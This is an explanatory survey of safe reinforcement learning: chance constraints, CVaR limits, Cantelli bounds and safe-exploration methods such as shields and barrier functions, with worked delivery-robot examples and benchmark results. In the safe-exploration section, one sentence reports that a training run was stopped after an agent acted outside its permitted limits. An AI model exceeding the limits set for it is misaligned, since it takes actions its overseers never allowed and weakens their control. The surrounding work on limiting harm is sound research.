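A designer who tests a million policies one at a time on the same data and keeps the one that looks best may well have picked a policy that did well by chance. Lu and Yi's method, published in 2026, produces a bound on the violation probability that holds for every policy at once. They call it a Bellman distributional certificate, after Richard Bellman, whose equations calculate long-run values by working backwards from the end.

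The method first adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at ℓ and falls by the discounted cost of each action. To get a finite table, Lu and Yi cut the trajectory off at a step after which the remaining costs can't matter much, and set aside a small part of the budget to cover them. They then divide the budget into small units, rounding the starting amount down and every cost up, so any trajectory that violates the real limit also fails the rounded test. In their battery experiment, described below, a limit of 0.30 became 196 units over 48 steps.

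For a given policy, let q(s, b, t) be the probability of eventually failing the test from state s, with b units of budget left at step t. At the last step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. At earlier steps, if the policy takes action a,

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − charge, t + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An exhausted budget stays exhausted. As an illustration, suppose the delivery robot takes route C twice in one shift. Before the second trip, with the budget intact, q is 0.5%. Before the first it is 0.5% × 1 + 99.5% × 0.5% = 0.9975%, because a death on the first trip makes the violation certain.

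The calculation needs transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Lu and Yi assume a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action. They draw n samples for each pair and construct a confidence set, which contains all the probability distributions that fit the samples well enough. The sets are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − ζ, every one of them contains the true distribution. The certificate then replaces the average in the equation with the worst case:

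q̄(s, b, t) = max Σ p(s′) × q̄(s′, b − charge, t + 1)

where the maximum is over the distributions p in the confidence set. If 100 simulated trips along route C produced no death, the observed frequency would be zero, but the set would still include distributions in which people die, and q̄ would take account of them.

If the sets contain the true distributions, q̄ is at least the true violation probability for every policy the table can represent. This holds even for policies chosen after looking at the data, so nobody has to correct for the number of policies considered. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificate is below δ by at least a small margin. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved".

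A safe policy may exist even when the result is unresolved. Either there are too few samples to certify one, or every safe policy is too close to the limit. The designer can collect more samples, but the method provides no policy to use in the meantime.

### How many samples the certificate needs

Suppose there are S states and A actions. Lu and Yi compare the learned policy with the best one whose violation probability, by the rounded test, is at least ρ below the tolerance. To get within ε of that policy's reward and satisfy the real constraint, the number of samples required grows as

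S × A × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how many next states each action can lead to. The first term is the price of estimating reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning also has to pay. The second is the price of certifying safety. Halving the margin quadruples it, because it is hard to tell a policy just inside the limit from one just outside.

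They also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case. An earlier bound, by Yi, Lu and Wu, grew with the square of the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in both terms. The new result supports their claim that chance constraints can be hard to compute with but not require an especially large amount of data.

The guarantee covers only deterministic policies and requires a known cap on the number of states that can follow any action. It also assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, a task closely related to the one Lu and Yi prove to be NP-hard. The guarantee therefore addresses how much data is needed, but not how much computation it takes to find the policy.

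For randomised policies, Lu and Yi give a second algorithm, which learns directly from trajectories. It gradually adjusts the policy, then tests one candidate on fresh trajectories and accepts it only if its estimated violation probability plus a margin is at most δ. Accepted policies have a statistical safety guarantee, but the search may end at a policy far from the best, and the candidate may fail the test. In a synthetic problem with δ set to 13%, training used 168 million trajectories and the final test used 602,267. The estimate plus the margin was 12.79%, so the algorithm accepted the policy.

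### How well the certificate performed

The main experiment simulated a battery on a power grid with 14 connection points. The controller could charge the battery, discharge it or leave it idle, and it earned reward for operating cheaply. A separate score measured how badly the power lines were overloaded, and the probability that its discounted total would exceed 0.30 had to be at most 15%. The problem had 880 state-action pairs, and Lu and Yi ran 60 trials at each sample size.

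With up to 1,000 samples per pair, every trial was unresolved. With 1,500, 59 of the 60 trials returned a policy, and with 5,000, all of them found the best permitted policy. Every returned policy satisfied the constraint. Lu and Yi also tested a learner that used the Markov substitute, with expected cost capped at 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. It returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer samples per pair.

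The best policy under the chance constraint earned a reward of 4.464, only about 0.2% more than the 4.455 earned by the best mixture that the substitute allowed. The benefit was larger in the synthetic problem, where the certified learner averaged 4.40 with 8 million samples per pair and the learner with the expected-cost limit averaged 3.91. The reward lost by using the substitute thus varies a great deal from problem to problem.

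The experiments are good evidence that the certificate errs on the side of safety. They are weaker evidence for the planning assumption, because the learner chose from only 145 policies in one problem and 256 in the other, few enough to check individually. A robot controlled by a neural network has far too many possible policies to check each one.

### Severity above the limit

For the delivery robot, the probabilities are known and the calculation is short. With ℓ = 10 and δ = 1%:

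| Route | Reward | Probability of a violation | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | yes |
| B | 8 | 4% | no |
| C | 10 | 0.5% | yes |
| D | 7 | 0 | yes |

Under the chance constraint, the robot takes route C, which has the highest reward, and kills someone about once in 200 trips. Under the expected-cost budget of 1, it killed someone about once in 1,200 trips. The chance constraint permits route C but excludes the route on which the robot breaks legs, because a broken leg and a death each count as one violation and broken legs are more frequent.

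Raising the cost of a death from 400 to 4,000 made deaths sixteen times rarer under a limit on expected cost, but it changes nothing under the chance constraint, because both figures are above 10. Reducing δ below 0.5% would stop the robot from always taking route C, though it could still take that route on some trips if it is allowed to randomise.

A better fix is to add a second constraint. Lu and Yi's formulation allows several, each with its own cost limit and tolerance, so the designer could also require P(C > 100) ≤ 0.01%. Deaths could then occur on at most one trip in 10,000. However, harms within the same cost band still count equally, so an accident that kills ten people counts the same as one that kills one. Conditional value at risk is a stricter substitute that accounts for the size of the worst harms.

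The constraint also stops limiting risk within a trajectory once a violation has happened. In the earlier shift of seven deliveries, with a tolerance of 1% for the whole shift, the robot can take route C twice, at a violation probability of 0.9975%, and has to use D for the other five trips. But if someone dies on the first trip, the shift counts as a violation whatever the robot does later, so the policy with the highest reward takes route C on all six remaining trips. The robot earns slightly more reward on average by making its two planned trips on route C at the start of the shift, because an early death leaves more trips unconstrained. The designer can remove this incentive by ending the trajectory at the first violation, which is practical for a delivery robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

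## Conditional value at risk, which limits the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst outcomes. Unlike the probability of a violation, it rises when accidents become deadlier, even if they are no more frequent. It therefore depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, as the legal test for recklessness does. Banks and insurers also use it, often calling it expected shortfall, to gauge their exposure to large losses.

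### Value at risk and the average beyond it

CVaR builds on value at risk, or VaR, which is the lowest level of cost that a trajectory exceeds with probability at most δ:

VaR(C) = the smallest η such that P(C > η) ≤ δ

CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction δ of trajectories. If a designer sets δ = 1% and ranks 1,000 simulated trajectories from most to least costly, CVaR is the average cost of the first ten and VaR is the cost of the eleventh. Requiring VaR to be at most ℓ is the same as imposing the chance constraint P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ, which doesn't limit how costly the first ten trajectories may be.

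The averaging requires care when a single outcome has a substantial probability. On the delivery robot's route C, 0.5% of trips end in a death, which has a cost of 400, and the rest are harmless. Half of the worst 1% of trips therefore end in a death and half are harmless, so their average cost is 200. VaR is 0 because the cost exceeds 0 on only 0.5% of trips.

A common shorter definition of CVaR is the average of all costs at or above VaR. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The two definitions agree when costs vary continuously, but they differ on route C. VaR there is 0 and every trip costs at least 0, so the shorter definition averages over all trips and gives 2. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions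 that are not continuous, which arise whenever a designer works with a finite set of scenarios or samples.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

Calculating CVaR from its definition requires finding VaR first, and VaR changes whenever the policy changes. In an earlier paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, presented a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. It uses the formula

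CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + (1/δ) × E[max(C − η, 0)] }

Here η is a trial threshold, and max(C − η, 0) is the amount by which a trajectory's cost exceeds it, or zero if the cost is lower. The expectation averages this excess over all trajectories. Dividing by δ turns it into an average over the worst fraction δ of trajectories, if η is at the right level.

The total is smallest when η equals VaR. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by P(C > η)/δ times as much, so the total falls as long as more than a fraction δ of trajectories have C > η. For route C with δ = 1%, η = 0 gives 100 × 0.5% × 400 = 200, while η = 100 gives 100 + 100 × 0.5% × 300 = 250. The minimum is at η = 0, the route's VaR. For route B, η = 0 gives 80 and η = 20 gives 20, which is both its VaR and its CVaR.

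A designer can therefore search for the policy and the threshold η together. Every value of η gives a number at least as high as the true CVaR, so a wrong η never understates the risk.

The formula also provides a short proof that a limit on CVaR enforces the chance constraint. Suppose CVaR ≤ ℓ.

1. With η set to VaR, the formula says that CVaR equals VaR plus a term that is never negative. So VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ ℓ.
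2. Any cost above ℓ is then also above VaR, so P(C > ℓ) ≤ P(C > VaR).
3. By the definition of VaR, P(C > VaR) ≤ δ. Hence P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ.

Similarly, Rockafellar and Uryasev note that an investment portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low VaR. But low VaR does not guarantee low CVaR, since route C has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 200.

If costs are never negative, a limit of ℓ on CVaR allows more severe harms less often. An outcome with a cost of x or more and probability p ≤ δ contributes at least p × x/δ to CVaR, so its probability can be at most δℓ/x. With δ = 1% and ℓ = 10, a death with a cost of 400 can happen on at most one trip in 4,000. Raising its cost to 4,000, which made no difference under the chance constraint, lowers the maximum to one trip in 40,000.

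### Coherent measures of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, argued that a good measure of risk should have four properties, and called measures with all four coherent. For costs X and Y, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X never exceeds Y, the risk of X is no greater than the risk of Y.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a to every outcome raises the risk by a.
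- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Subadditivity: the risk of X + Y is at most the risk of X plus the risk of Y.

VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose three delivery robots each make one trip along route C, and their accidents are independent. For any two of them, the probability of at least one death is 0.9975%, so the VaR of their combined cost at δ = 1% is 0. The third robot's VaR is also 0. For all three, the probability is 1.49%, so the VaR of their combined cost is 400.

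A company that checked its robots one at a time could therefore approve every robot and still have a fleet that breaks the limit. CVaR avoids this problem. The three robots' CVaRs of 200 each add up to 600, while the CVaR of their combined cost is about 403. If the individual CVaRs add up to no more than the fleet's limit, the fleet's CVaR is also within that limit, even if the robots' accidents are correlated.

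### Three limits and three different routes

The table compares the three kinds of limit for a robot that has to pick one route. The tolerance is 1%, the cost limit is 10 and the budget for expected cost is 1.

| Limit | A (reward 6) | B (reward 8) | C (reward 10) | D (reward 7) | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Probability of a cost above 10 at most 1% | 0 | 4% | 0.5% | 0 | C |
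| CVaR at most 10 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 1.5 | D |

The robot takes a different route under each limit. It breaks someone's leg once in 25 trips under the first, kills someone once in 200 trips under the second and jostles people on every trip under the third. The route also depends on the value at which each limit is set. With an expected-cost budget of 2, the robot would take route C, and a CVaR limit of 20 would allow route B.

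The limit based on Markov's inequality, which caps expected cost at δℓ = 0.1, would have excluded route D. When costs are never negative, CVaR is at most E[C]/δ, so every policy that meets the Markov limit also meets the CVaR limit. The CVaR limit is therefore a less restrictive way to guarantee the chance constraint, and in this example using it raises the reward from 6 to 7.

If the robot may randomise, the best policy still takes route C on about 4.3% of trips and D on the rest. This policy earns an average reward of 7.13 and kills someone about once in 4,700 trips, so a limit on CVaR makes deaths rare but does not rule them out.

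### CVaR as an objective and as a constraint

Much of the research on CVaR uses it as the objective, so the agent maximises its average reward over the worst outcomes. The designer must then again include harm in the reward as a penalty. Suppose the delivery robot loses w points per unit of cost and maximises its average score over the worst 1% of trips. With w = 1, route A scores 6 and route D scores 5.5, so the robot takes A. With w = 0.5, D scores 6.25, so the robot takes D. Routes B and C score below zero in both cases. The objective makes the robot cautious, but it does not specify how much harm is acceptable.

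A CVaR constraint leaves average reward as the objective and applies CVaR only to harm. Designers can also use CVaR in both the objective and the constraints, as Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) do in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*.

The designer must also decide whether the worst outcomes are whole trajectories or single steps. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost of one period in a system that runs indefinitely, such as a machine that needs periodic replacement. Their method learns from a single continuous run, without knowing any probabilities, and keeps adjusting its estimate of VaR as the policy changes. They acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. The choice between steps and trajectories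 matters for a shift of seven deliveries along route D, where each trip has a CVaR of 1.5, well within a limit of 10, but the whole shift has a CVaR of 10.5.

### Learning under a CVaR constraint

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, showed how to train an agent with a limit on either the CVaR or the violation probability of a trajectory's total cost. They derived the gradient of the Lagrangian, which gives the direction in which to adjust the policy. For an agent that maximises reward under a CVaR limit, the Lagrangian is

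L = E[R] − λ × (η + (1/δ) × E[max(C − η, 0)] − ℓ)

The expression in brackets is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula minus the limit. Their policy-gradient method repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the reward and cost of each trajectory.
2. Raise η if more than a fraction δ of the trajectories cost more than η, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Adjust the policy so that actions from high-reward trajectories become more likely. For trajectories that cost more than η, make the actions less likely in proportion to λ × (C − η)/δ.
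4. Adjust λ as in other Lagrangian methods, according to how far the estimated CVaR is above or below ℓ.

The threshold η changes fastest and the multiplier λ slowest, so η can settle near each policy's VaR. Step 3 weights each outcome above the threshold by how far its cost exceeds η, so severity affects what the agent learns. If η is 10, a death with a cost of 400 has 39 times the weight of a broken leg with a cost of 20, whereas an all-or-nothing indicator would give them equal weight.

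Lee and colleagues object that Chow and colleagues do not establish a meaningful relation between the Lagrangian problem and the original constrained problem. Without one, the best reward under the constraint could be lower than the value of the Lagrangian problem. Lee and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring CVaR over single steps, weighted by how often the policy reaches them. For fixed thresholds, their problem becomes an ordinary constrained problem with modified rewards, which has no duality gap under Slater's condition. Their Lagrangian is exact if the condition holds throughout a range of thresholds around the best ones. The guarantee does not cover the CVaR of a whole trajectory, which is the relevant measure if someone can be hurt only once.

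### Why CVaR has no simple Bellman equation

Bellman equations compute the expected future cost of each state from the expected future costs of the states that may follow it. This works because a suitably weighted average of several averages is the overall average.

CVaR lacks this property. Suppose a robot runs into fog on 10% of its trips, and in fog it has a 1% chance of an accident that costs 100. The overall accident probability is 0.1%, so the CVaR at δ = 1% is 0.1% × 100/1% = 10. Working backwards, we first compute the CVaR in fog, which is 100 because the worst 1% of outcomes there are all accidents. We then assign that value to every foggy trip. These are 10% of all trips, so they fill the worst 1%, and applying CVaR again at the start of the trip also gives 100, ten times the correct figure.

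Some researchers choose this nested version of CVaR because it is easier to compute. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that it is harder to interpret and often makes agents too cautious. Other algorithms split the CVaR of a whole trajectory into separate steps in a different way. Muni and colleagues report that later work found that several of these algorithms optimise the wrong objective and can miss the best policy.

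Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott found an exact solution in 2011. For a fixed η, minimising CVaR means minimising the expected excess over η, and the agent can calculate that excess if it knows its total cost so far. The only history it needs is therefore how much of η remains, which can be added to the state as one variable. Lu and Yi's certificate tracks a remaining budget for the same reason. A separate search then finds the best η.

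In this version, the learner receives a signal only at the end of the task. If a robot kills someone on the first trip of a shift, the excess cost counts only when the shift is over. The problem is more serious in a task with no end. Muni and colleagues prove that if the learner's estimates stay within any fixed bounds, the only solution of Bäuerle and Ott's equation is zero everywhere, so every action appears equally good.

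Their remedy is to charge each increase in the excess when it happens. In terms of cost, and without discounting, if z is the remaining part of η and an action costs c, the charge is

max(c − z, 0) − max(−z, 0)

With η = 10, a death on the first trip brings an immediate charge of 390. Six jostlings along route D bring no charge, because they use only 9 of the 10 units, and a seventh brings a charge of 0.5. The charges add up to the final excess, so the best policy is unchanged. With discounting, the new equation has a unique and informative solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting estimates.

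Because z can take any value in a range, Muni and colleagues divide the range into a grid and prove bounds on the resulting error. One run of their algorithm finds policies for all values of δ. They use CVaR as the objective, but the same charges work when CVaR is a constraint. If η and λ are fixed, the designer can subtract λ/δ times each charge from the reward and train the agent by ordinary methods.

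### Estimating the tail with neural networks

For agents with large state spaces, several recent methods train a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost and then average its upper tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* does this too, but adjusts λ using the CVaR of recent trajectories, so the penalty reflects the harm that actually occurred. It also proves that if the network's predicted distribution has a root-mean-square error of e, the error in CVaR is at most e/√δ. At δ = 1%, this bound is ten times e.

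The method had the lowest cost in seven of ten simulated tasks. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, the method's cost was 3.6, compared with 10.6 for an earlier CVaR method, and its reward was also higher. These figures are episode costs rather than CVaRs, so they are only indirect evidence that the method controls the worst outcomes.

Errors in estimating the tail can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. McCarthy and colleagues tested the earlier method in a maze where the agent could reach its goal by a short path with a small risk of a very high cost, or by a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. When the risk was low enough, the agent took neither path, which they attribute to it overestimating the cost of the long one. With their own method, the agent found the long path by exploring with more optimistic estimates of cost and reward.

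### Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess, whose experiments also supplied the earlier figures for CPO, avoid estimating the tail directly. Their method, Canary, limits the violation probability using only the mean and variance of cost. If μ is the mean and σ² the variance, Cantelli's inequality states that, for any t > 0,

P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

Setting t = ℓ − μ gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If μ is below ℓ, this bound is at most δ exactly when

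μ + σ × √(1/δ − 1) ≤ ℓ

At δ = 2%, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The margin is larger because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, including those with rare but very high costs. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

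Every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. The first implication follows from an earlier result that, among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the highest possible VaR equals the highest possible CVaR. The Cantelli constraint keeps the highest possible VaR within ℓ, so the policy's actual CVaR is also within ℓ.

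Each step in the chain excludes some acceptable policies. For example, the robot that mixes routes C and D meets the CVaR limit, and its cost exceeds 10 on only 0.02% of trips. But Cantelli's bound on that probability is about 32%, so the Cantelli constraint excludes the policy.

Training an agent under this constraint requires a step-by-step signal for the variance. If the agent has accumulated a cost of y and its next action costs c, the squared total rises by c² + 2yc. Canary uses this increase as a second cost and adds y to the state, then updates the policy in small steps as CPO does. If no nearby policy has an average cost within ℓ, it reduces the average first. If the average is within ℓ but no nearby policy meets the Cantelli constraint, it reduces the violation of that constraint. It optimizes reward only when both constraints can be met. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case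 bound to these reward updates. Like the original, the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 and does not account for estimation errors.

### Why small tolerances make estimates unstable

The case for Canary is that it can use more of the data than an indicator or CVaR can. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 trajectories, δ is 1%, and 0.5% of the trajectories exceed the cost limit. The agent learns from five trajectories on average with an indicator, and from ten with CVaR. With the mean and variance, it learns from every trajectory that has any cost.

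Tangri and Calliess prove, under several assumptions about the distribution of costs, that the variance of each estimate relative to its squared size varies in inverse proportion to these counts. As δ shrinks, the estimates for the indicator and CVaR become noisier, while those for Canary remain stable. Measurements in their frozen-lake task showed the same pattern.

The advantage requires costs to be common. If no more than a fraction δ of trajectories have any cost, CVaR and Canary learn from the same trajectories. This happens on route C, where 99.5% of trips have no cost. Canary is therefore better suited to harms that build up from frequent small costs, such as wear or battery drain, than to rare accidents with no warning signs.

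### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments compared Canary with CVaR-CPO, which adds a CVaR limit to CPO, and CPPO, which adds one to PPO through an adjustable penalty. The set-up was the same as in the earlier comparison of CPO with PPO, with 30 training runs per task and a tolerance of 2%.

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a limited battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
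| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| Robot moving to a target among hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest average violation rate in every task, and 82 of its 90 runs stayed within the tolerance. The CVaR methods often exceeded it. A policy whose true CVaR meets the constraint provably stays within the tolerance, but the agents had to rely on noisy estimates of CVaR.

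Canary earned about 60% less reward than CPO with the four-legged robot, 67% less among the hazards and 30% less on the lake, though CPO, which used the indicator, rarely met the tolerance. It also earned about 94% less than PPO, which ignored the limit, both with the robot and among the hazards. Among the hazards, CVaR-CPO met the tolerance in as many runs as Canary and had a higher average reward, but its results varied too much between runs to establish a clear difference.

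In the first two tasks, every Canary run violated the Cantelli constraint on average over the second half of training. The constraint required the average cost to be 7 standard deviations below the limit, but it was typically 6.1 below for the four-legged robot and 5.0 below among the hazards. Most runs still met the 2% tolerance because the inequality allows for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred. On the lake, 22 of the 30 runs stayed inside the constraint and gave up reward that it would have permitted. The results therefore support Canary as a cautious training method, but the constraint's guarantee does not explain its success in the first two tasks.

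Tangri and Calliess also tested the assumption, used in some earlier methods, that costs follow a normal distribution. For the four-legged robot, that assumption predicts about one violation in a billion trajectories, but the actual rate was two million times higher.

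## Safe exploration, which limits harm during learning

The limits described so far apply to a policy, but an agent that learns by trial uses many policies before it settles on one. Some of them may be far more dangerous than the final one. Safe exploration means learning by trial while limiting harm during the trials. This is a practical problem. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent acted outside its permitted limits.

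### Three promises

A training method can promise any of three things:

- The final policy is safe. Harm during training does not count.
- Every policy tried in training is safe. Each one meets the limit on expected cost, violation probability or CVaR.
- Every action taken is safe. The agent never does anything unsafe, during training or afterwards.

Suppose the delivery robot has an expected-cost budget of 1. The first promise allows it to take route C on 10,000 training trips and kill about 50 people, as long as its final policy meets the budget. The second allows it to take route B on every training trip, because B's expected cost is 0.8, even though it will break a leg about once in 25 trips. The third, with violations defined by the cost limit of 10, allows only routes A and D throughout training.

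Many popular methods aim only for safety by the end of training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* that methods which fold the safety cost into the training objective become safe only as training nears its end, with no assurance before then. CPO is designed to keep the agent safe during training as well, but its guarantee is loose and it exceeded tight budgets in practice.

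### Why the last two promises need prior knowledge

An agent faces two buttons for the first time. One is harmless, the other causes harm K, and the agent has no information about which is which. If it presses the left button with probability p and the right one otherwise, its expected harm is pK if the left button is the harmful one and (1 − p)K if the right one is. At least one of these numbers is K/2 or more. If the limit on expected harm is below K/2, any starting policy will therefore break it in at least one of the two cases, so no method can guarantee that the first policy is safe. No method can guarantee that every action is safe either, since the first button pressed may be the harmful one.

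If the agent knows that the left button is harmless, it can keep the second promise by pressing the right button with probability b/K, where b is the budget. Its expected cost is then at most b, even if the right button is harmful. This does not help with the third promise, because each press of a harmful button does the same damage however rarely the agent presses it. To keep the third promise and still learn, the agent needs information about the right button before pressing it, such as a model that predicts what the button does or grounds for assuming that similar actions have similar costs.

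### Expanding a known safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, rely on similarity. Their method tunes a setting, such as a robot's speed, when the effect of each value is unknown:

1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Test a setting and calculate how bad its true safety score could plausibly be, given the measurement error.
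3. Add every other setting that must be safe even in that case, given a limit on how fast the score can change between neighbouring settings.
4. Choose the next test from the enlarged set. The candidates are settings that might be the best and settings whose test might enlarge the set further, and the method picks the most uncertain of them.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a robot must be able to stop within 2 metres, and the designer knows that its stopping distance grows by at most 2 metres for each extra metre per second. At 1 metre per second, its measured stopping distance is 0.5 metres, with an error of up to 0.1. The true distance is at most 0.6 metres, which leaves 1.4 metres to spare, so any speed up to 1.7 metres per second is safe. If a test at 1.7 measures a distance of 1.4 metres, the safe speed limit rises to 1.95 metres per second.

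With high probability, the method never tests an unsafe setting and comes close to the best setting it can reach through safe steps. It will miss a better setting if it would have to test unsafe ones to get there. The guarantee also depends on the assumed rate of change. If the designer had assumed 0.5 metres instead of 2, the method would have treated 3.8 metres per second as safe after the first test, even though the robot might need far more than 2 metres to stop at that speed.

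The 2015 method makes one-off choices, but Wachi and colleagues list later studies that apply the idea to sequences of actions, with planetary exploration and medical treatment as intended uses. In these studies, the cost must stay below a threshold at every step. Wachi and colleagues also describe a version in which the threshold changes over time, as a speed limit does during a drive.

### Staying where return is possible

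An agent that takes several actions in a row can get stuck. A rover that descends into a crater may never climb out, even if each metre of the descent was harmless. Wachi and colleagues explain that conventional reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that this assumption is false when a mistake is catastrophic.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) replaced the assumption with a requirement that the agent keep the probability that it can return to its starting point above a chosen level. The agent starts with a belief about the environment, which is a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, and looks for a policy that visits unfamiliar states while meeting the requirement. As it collects data, it updates the belief and plans again. They proved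 that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of policies that all meet the requirement. The agent may therefore explore less than it safely could, and its safety depends on how accurate its initial belief is.

The requirement protects the agent better than it protects bystanders. A delivery robot that has killed a pedestrian can still drive home, so it can still meet the requirement. The designer can prevent this by including the pedestrian's condition in the state, because the robot then can't return to a state in which the pedestrian is alive. But that would also rule out harmless changes that can't be undone, the objection Ray and colleagues raised to reversibility as a standard of safety.

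### Shields that block actions

A shield is a program that stands between the agent and its surroundings and stops unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "never enter the crossing while someone is on it".
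2. The designer supplies a simplified model that lists everything the surroundings might do after each action.
3. Software treats the situation as a game against the surroundings and finds all the states from which the agent can keep the rule whatever they do.
4. In each state, the shield allows only actions that keep the agent within that set.

The third step makes the shield look ahead. If a robot needs two steps to stop, the shield prevents it from going at full speed two steps before a crossing, even though the robot has not yet broken any rule. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it.

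This keeps the third promise from the first training step onward, even if the agent has learned nothing. But the guarantee depends on the model. If a pedestrian runs faster than the model allows, the shield may let the robot go too fast. The model also includes what can happen but not how likely it is, so the shield must guard against the worst case, such as a death on route C. It would block the delivery robot from routes B and C no matter how rare the accidents were. A designer willing to accept a small risk can't express that in the rule.

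### Control barrier functions

Robots with continuous motion have too many states to list, and engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function m(s) that measures the safety margin in state s, with m(s) ≥ 0 in the safe region. The controller allows an action only if

m(next state) ≥ (1 − a) × m(current state)

where a is a number above 0 and at most 1. After t steps, the margin is at least (1 − a)^t times its initial value, so it never becomes negative. If a robot must stay half a metre from a kerb and is 2 metres away, its margin is 1.5 metres. With a = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 1.2, so the robot may move 0.3 metres closer. At a margin of 0.5 it may move only 0.1 metres closer. When the agent proposes an action that fails the test, the controller substitutes the nearest one that passes.

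The method assumes that the designer can predict the next state and that every safe state has at least one action that passes the test. A function that ignores momentum can violate the second assumption, because a fast robot near the kerb may be unable to slow down in time. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) weakens the first assumption by starting from an approximate model and learning its errors from data.

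Chen and colleagues object that designers don't always have a model of the dynamics or a default safe controller. Their method trains a neural network to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe over the coming steps. The agent may take actions that lower this probability while it is above the required level, but must take actions that raise it once it falls below. They report almost no violations during training in simulation, and 65% fewer than existing methods in two tasks with real robots. But the network learns what is dangerous by trial and error, so its estimates are least reliable at the start of training, when the agent most needs them.

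### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An almost-sure limit requires the total cost of a trajectory to stay within ℓ with probability 1. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can train the agent. It adds the remaining budget to the state, as some of the methods for chance constraints and CVaR do, and replaces the reward with a large penalty whenever the budget is negative. If some policy can satisfy the limit and the penalty is high enough, the best policy for the modified problem keeps the total cost of every trajectory within ℓ.

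On a shift of seven deliveries with ℓ = 10, the best policy takes route D six times, for a total cost of 9, and route A once. The guarantee covers every trajectory, but only under the final policy. During training, the robot learns that route B is forbidden by taking it, breaking someone's leg and receiving the penalty. In a second paper from the same year, *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, Sootla and colleagues change the budget on a schedule during training. This reduced violations in their experiments but does not rule them out.

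### Starting from a policy known to be safe

In October 2026, Li, Shu and colleagues proved a version of the second promise in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their learner can pursue several rewards at once, such as speed and low energy use, while keeping one or more expected costs below fixed thresholds. In the main version, the learner knows a policy that stays strictly below every threshold, along with that policy's expected costs. For a self-driving car, they suggest using a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits as this policy.

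In each episode, meaning one complete run, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates a promising new policy, using optimistic estimates of reward so that unfamiliar actions look attractive.
2. It calculates the highest expected cost that the new policy could have, given the data so far.
3. If that cost is above the threshold, it works out how often it must use the known policy instead so that the average of the two stays within the threshold.
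4. It makes a random choice between the two policies with those odds and follows the chosen one to the end of the episode.

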